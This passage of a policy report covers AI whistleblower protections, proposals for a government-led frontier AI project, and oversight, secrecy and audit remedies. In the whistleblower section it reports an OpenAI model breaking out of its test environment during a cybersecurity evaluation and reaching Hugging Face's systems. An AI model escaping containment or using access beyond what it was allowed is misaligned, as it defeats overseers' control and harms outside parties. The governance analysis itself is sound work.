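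Other employees depend on general whistleblower laws. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), most state laws apart from New York's protect only reports of legal violations. Illinois's general Whistleblower Act is another exception because it protects any employee who tells a government agency, in good faith, about a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. None of these laws makes it legal to give classified details to a state official.

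#### Contractors' staff

An AI developer's employees count as contractor staff when they work on a government project, and their federal whistleblower protection depends heavily on which agency is the customer. If an engineer works on an Army logistics contract, for example, a federal statute forbids her employer to punish her for reporting a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety related to the contract. She can complain to the Defense Department's inspector general, and can sue her employer if the department denies relief or fails to act within 210 days.

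If she does the same job for the NSA, that statute does not protect her reports about the agency's activities or about anything she discovered while working for it. A different law has protected employees of intelligence contractors since 2018, but it leaves enforcement to the president and gives them no right to sue. They can complain to an inspector general and then request a review by an outside panel of inspectors general.

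The government can also end an engineer's career in secret work by withdrawing her clearance. Federal law forbids agencies to do this in retaliation for a lawful report. But the Supreme Court held in 1988 that outside bodies generally may not review the government's decisions about who should have a clearance, so she would have to rely mainly on reviews within the executive branch.

#### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

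Senator Charles Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Both were still proposals in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues wrote about them.

The bill would protect AI employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken the law. The danger would not have to reach California's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had warned a government body about that risk beforehand.

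The amendment would extend the same protection to contractors. That could help the engineer on the NSA project unless Congress copied the exclusion for intelligence work from the existing contractor statute. Both versions would stop employers from using arbitration clauses signed in advance to keep retaliation claims out of court. But they regulate employers, so an agency could still withdraw the engineer's clearance, and she would still need a cleared recipient for any classified details.

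## Proposals for a government-led frontier AI project

State legislators wrote the safety laws on the assumption that private companies would build the most capable models. Since 2024 several authors have proposed or planned for a project in which the US government would direct that work, alone or with allies. States generally cannot regulate the federal government, so California, New York and Illinois could not make such a project report its accidents. Oversight would depend on the project's design, and most of these authors have thought much more about engineers and officials than about the shareholders of the companies involved.

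### The call for a new Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as humans at every mental task. This is the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved. The recommendation asks Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and to have the secretary of defense give AI equipment a "DX rating".

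Suppliers must fill orders with a DX rating, the highest priority the government can give, before all others. Suppose a factory can make 100,000 AI chips in a quarter and has promised them all to a listed developer. If a DX-rated order for 60,000 arrives, the developer gets only 40,000 on time. Its shareholders would probably receive no compensation. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company lost a valuable contract because the government requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output, and the Supreme Court held that the government owed the company nothing. The developer could at least tell investors about the delay, since a priority rating is not normally secret.

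The Commission did not propose a body to oversee the program or say who could halt it. The recommendation is only a few lines long, so the commissioners may have expected Congress to supply these details. Congress does not appear to have created the program.

### The Genesis Mission

A year later President Trump made the same comparison for a different kind of project. His executive order of November 24, 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The mission applies AI to science and aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). It does not take over frontier developers. The Energy Department is connecting its supercomputers, data and laboratories so that researchers can train scientific models and AI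 agents can help run experiments.

*US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) reported that several agencies were contributing to the mission. *The Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2025), a page the department has since updated, lists more than $800 million in commitments from partners. The first awards went to nearly 300 projects in energy, basic science and national security, according to *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (Department of Energy, 2026). In October, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026) put the first-year total at 297.

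Companies take part by agreement and keep their shareholders and boards. The order requires the energy secretary to write policies on who owns and may license inventions made under the Mission, including those from AI-directed experiments. Investors in a partner company would want to know these terms, and whether an agency could classify a model the company trained for the department.

The order requires the energy secretary to report to the president every year on the Mission's progress and partnerships. It does not require a report to Congress or the public, and it does not list accidents among the topics to be covered. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the order a timely opportunity to modernize oversight of research, such as in biotechnology, that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends.

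Congress can still refuse to fund the Mission, since much of the order depends on available appropriations. Lawmakers can use this power most easily when the dispute is about money. For example, Zhang writes that Darío Gil, who leads the Mission, has denied reports that his office diverts research funds to it. Congress can check the accounts, but the order gives it no comparable way to learn about a dangerous experiment.

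### A central project with a safety board

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes ways to make a government-led AGI project safer, without taking a position on whether the government should centralize AGI development. The main proposal is a board of civilian technical experts with legal power from Congress to approve or forbid large training runs and some uses of the resulting models. One precedent is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, with no more than three from one party. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them. Unlike the nuclear board, which can only make recommendations, the AGI board would make binding decisions.

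The project would stop for a board vote before training a model, after the main stage of training, before its own staff used the model, and whenever the model was about to gain access to new systems. Each time, engineers would have to present a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence), and a supermajority of the board would have to accept it before the project could continue. If the board had five members and required two-thirds of the votes, any two members could block the next step.

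Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project to set red lines in advance. It would have to halt if a model showed certain abilities, perhaps including guiding an amateur through making and using a biological weapon. Other red lines would limit how much authority AI systems could have over the project's own research. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run immediately, though longer pauses would need more senior approval. The president could also order a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for models much more capable than today's, and accepts that following the proposed rules strictly would therefore delay AGI.

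#### Who could stop it from outside

The board is formally independent, but almost everyone else who could stop the project would work for the president. Inspectors general and Congress's audit office, GAO, can expose problems but cannot stop a training run. A special inspector general could audit the project, and GAO could review its spending. The Defense Department's inspector general already sends Congress two reports a year, which must become public within 60 days, except for material that could threaten national security.

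Presidents can also remove overseers. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's. A judge later ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. Congress could try to protect the board's members from dismissal, but recent Supreme Court decisions have strengthened presidents' power to dismiss agency heads. A president who believed that China was about to win a race to AGI would have a strong motive to replace a board that repeatedly voted no.

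#### What would happen to the companies

The paper supposes that many laboratory employees, perhaps most, might join the project. It also notes that the government might use the Defense Production Act to force companies to accept contracts and to take control of the necessary computing power, with results similar to nationalization. The paper does not discuss shareholders, but they would then own a company that had lost much of its staff and its access to the best chips.

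The directors would still owe the company their usual duties but would have no authority over the project. DuPont's directors could at least vote on the Manhattan Project contract in 1942. If a company had to accept a contract, its board could only argue about payment, and directors without clearances might not know what the company's contribution was worth.

The project's red lines would replace the companies' published safety policies. Hastings-Woodhouse sees this as an advantage because a single project would not have to weaken its safeguards to keep up with a domestic competitor, something Anthropic's policy has allowed. But the companies' policies are public, and the paper does not say whether the project's red lines would be. The paper also leaves the risk of concentrated power to other researchers, although its contingency plans cover an attempted coup by project insiders.

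### A partnership with allies

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives companies and their investors a larger role, proposing that the United States, its allies and companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly fund frontier training runs. The proposal is modeled on the F-35 fighter program, in which the United States leads, allied governments share the cost and private contractors build the aircraft.

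The partners would start with a pilot project and build larger computing clusters if it succeeded. Later, chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. Companies that stayed outside could buy older chips, train smaller models or build on the partnership's models.

#### Buying, seizing or bypassing the companies

Belfield thinks nationalization is very unlikely because the government would have to pay trillions of dollars for the companies or seize them. The share sales of 2026 support this cost estimate. At their offering prices, SpaceX and Anthropic alone were worth about $3.3 trillion, although SpaceX's valuation included its rockets and satellites.

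Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to take the AI companies without bailing out their owners, but the Constitution requires just compensation for seized property. The R Street Institute opposes government control of AI altogether in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Belfield wants companies to profit from the partnership, partly because the government needs their willing cooperation. But shareholders could lose heavily even if ownership didn't change. Much of Anthropic's value, for example, depends on its ability to train frontier models. If only the partnership could buy the necessary chips, that value might collapse, and the steel case suggests that the government might owe shareholders nothing. Shareholders' protection would come from the terms directors negotiated before joining, which Belfield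 leaves open.

#### What allies could do

The US government would probably make the final decisions after consulting its partners. Allies could object or withdraw, and some control technology the project would need. For example, the Dutch company ASML makes essential chipmaking machines, and Taiwan's TSMC makes the most advanced chips. None of the other proposals gives outsiders as much practical power. Still, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea might hesitate to use that power because they rely on American military protection.

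Belfield ranks an allied project above private and purely national ones for safety, legitimacy and peacefulness, but below both for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments, offered as a contribution to a debate. He calls for oversight by Congress and the courts but does not specify how it would work, and he does not discuss what would happen to companies' existing safety policies.

He does suggest that the partnership could show redacted risk assessments to rival governments to reassure them. Unless the partnership also published those assessments, Chinese officials might know more about an American company's main project than the company's shareholders did.

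### Secret decisions with public records

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that could apply to private laboratories, government agencies or a joint project. Organizations would record every important decision about a frontier system before acting on it. The record would name the person who decided and describe the evidence, any challenge to the decision and whether anyone could still reverse it. The organization would add the outcome later. An independent supervisor would read the full record, and the public would read a summary.

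Government programs could classify a record's contents but not its existence. Anything left out of the public summary would need a stated reason and a time limit. For example, a public entry might show that on March 3 a named official approved wider use of a model on a military network over a reviewer's objection. The reviewer's reasons might stay secret for a year because they describe a weapon. Investors would not learn those reasons, but a director without a clearance could ask the chief executive whether the company had dealt with the objection.

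This rule conflicts with current law. The 2009 order on classification lets an agency refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists if its existence is secret, and the government does not acknowledge some special access programs. A new entry could reveal that a program had started, and a specialist's name could suggest its subject. The project could reduce this risk by publishing only ranges for the numbers of decisions and overridden objections, as companies do when reporting the surveillance orders they receive. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off between security and openness but do not resolve it.

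#### Who could say no

The proposal has three stages. In the first, laboratories would only publish their records, the time they take to build and check each model, and the checks they must finish before going further. No outsider would gain the power to stop anything at this stage. In the second, a contract would let an outside supervisor halt certain training runs, releases and uses of AI agents. The third stage would be legislation, because a laboratory could withdraw from a contract.

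Shareholders and directors would keep their positions under this plan. The supervisor would take a concern first to a senior manager, then to the company's board, and finally to an independent body. Published safety commitments would also become easier to check. But on a classified program, the agency in charge could refuse the supervisor access. The paper suggests that legislatures attach conditions to funding. This might solve the access problem, but the paper does not design a supervisor for secret work.

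Three authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the idea. They acknowledge that the theories they cite do not prove their measures would work.

### Deeks's double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House national security lawyer, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that secrecy and AI make each other's problems worse. The public cannot see how security agencies make decisions, and officials there often cannot tell how an AI system reached its conclusion. The public normally relies on Congress, the courts, and government lawyers and inspectors to check secret work. Opaque AI makes it harder for these overseers to tell whether an agency acted lawfully and competently.

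When an analyst recommends a strike on a building, a military lawyer can ask why and may discover that the analyst misread a photograph. If the recommendation comes from a model, the lawyer may get a probability and a list of data sources but no explanation to test, and a lawmaker who later reviews the strike would know even less.

Deeks thinks useful checks remain. Congress could regulate the riskiest uses of AI somewhat as it regulates covert action, which requires the president's written approval and notice to lawmakers. Agencies can set stricter rules for themselves. Allies that share intelligence can set conditions on how the United States uses it, and technology companies can question or refuse uses they understand better than Congress does.

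Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is good evidence that companies can act as a check on the government, but also that the government can punish them for doing so. A centralized project would largely remove this check because its engineers would work under government direction. An allied partnership would preserve more of it.

### The case for secrecy

The best reason for secrecy is to prevent theft. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met even the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a research institute, so none could be confident of stopping criminal gangs or disloyal employees, let alone foreign states. A thief who copied a model's weights could use the model without paying to train it. Publishing where the project stored the weights and how it protected them would make theft easier.

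Publishing some findings would also be dangerous. A detailed report on how a model helped design a pathogen could teach readers how to design one. The encryption weaknesses of 2026 gave officials and laboratories a similar reason for caution. Withholding a dangerous method is easier to justify than withholding the fact that a test went badly.

Secrecy might even improve scrutiny, because a few well-informed critics with the power to act could achieve more than thousands of people reading a vague public report. The public now sees mainly what AI companies choose to publish. Cleared inspectors with the same access as employees could read failed tests, internal objections and security reports that no company would release to its competitors. Engineers might also speak more openly to someone legally bound to keep their answers secret.

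The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for secret government projects. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman's committee on war spending asked about the plutonium plant, but Truman dropped the inquiry at the secretary of war's request. A few congressional leaders learned about the bomb in 1944 and helped fund it, but they were in no position to question the science. Despite the secrecy, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. Belfield adds that secrecy later helped produce mistaken American fears of falling behind in bombers and missiles.

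In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The analogy is particularly weak on secrecy because a frontier developer sells to millions of people, while the bomb had one customer. A flaw that first appeared in a secret version of the developer's model could affect all of those people.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Main cost | What shareholders and the public learn |
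|---|---|---|
| Cleared outside auditors | Clearances and scarce experts | The auditor's conclusion, if the agency lets them publish it |
| Classified annex with a public summary | Writing and reviewing two versions | Totals, dates and a general account |
| Expiry dates on secrecy | Regular reviews and the risk of releasing facts too soon | The details, but late |
| Reports to Congress | Lawmakers' time and cleared staff | Usually nothing directly |

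Any of these would be harder to staff than to fund. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board costs about $42 million a year. Ten years of a similar body would cost less than half a percent of a $100 billion computing cluster, and Belfield expects later clusters to cost more. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that few experts understand both AI and auditing, and many of the best candidates have worked for the companies they would have to examine.

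#### Auditors and annexes

An auditor who has full access but cannot publish any findings helps the government more than shareholders. An agency could let a cleared auditor publish one sentence confirming that no classified fact made the company's latest report misleading. The Pentagon's reviewers do not check for this because they look only for secrets. If the auditor refused to sign, the company would have to correct the report or remove the misleading passage. The agency might object that the absence of the auditor's statement would reveal bad news.

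Classified annexes require fewer resources and are already common. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, for example, puts some of what it learns from government briefings in its public report and the rest in a classified annex. The quality of a public summary depends heavily on who writes it. The head of a project could write an accurate summary that includes only reassuring facts. An inspector general would be a better author, especially if Congress fixed in advance which figures to publish, so that nobody could quietly drop one in a bad year. These figures could include the number of halted training runs, injuries and overridden objections.

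#### Expiry dates

Expiry dates do little to limit secrecy if the agency that wants it can extend it alone, as agencies can with patent secrecy orders. An outside body should have to approve each extension.

The length of classification also matters to investors, who must bring a Rule 10b-5 suit within five years of the violation and a Section 11 suit within three years of the share sale. Under the usual ten-year classification, the evidence would become public long after both deadlines. A three-year deadline for releasing unclassified summaries of costs and warnings would be more useful to them, and most frontier models would be obsolete by then.

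#### Reports to Congress

Congress can cut off a project's money, which auditors, annexes and expiry dates cannot do. The Defense Department must already send the defense committees a yearly report on its special access programs, and must normally notify them 30 days before starting a new one. For the most sensitive programs, the secretary of defense can inform only the chair and ranking minority member of each committee.

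The few lawmakers briefed on a secret AI project may not be able to judge what they hear. After a 2003 briefing on the NSA's secret surveillance program, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, wrote to the vice president that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not evaluate the program without consulting staff or outside experts. A lawmaker reviewing a safety case for an advanced model would need even more technical help.

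Congress could give each committee a few cleared AI specialists and have the project's outside auditor report to them directly. The best time to impose these conditions would be in the project's first budget, because a threat to stop the project would no longer be credible once the government had spent too much on it.
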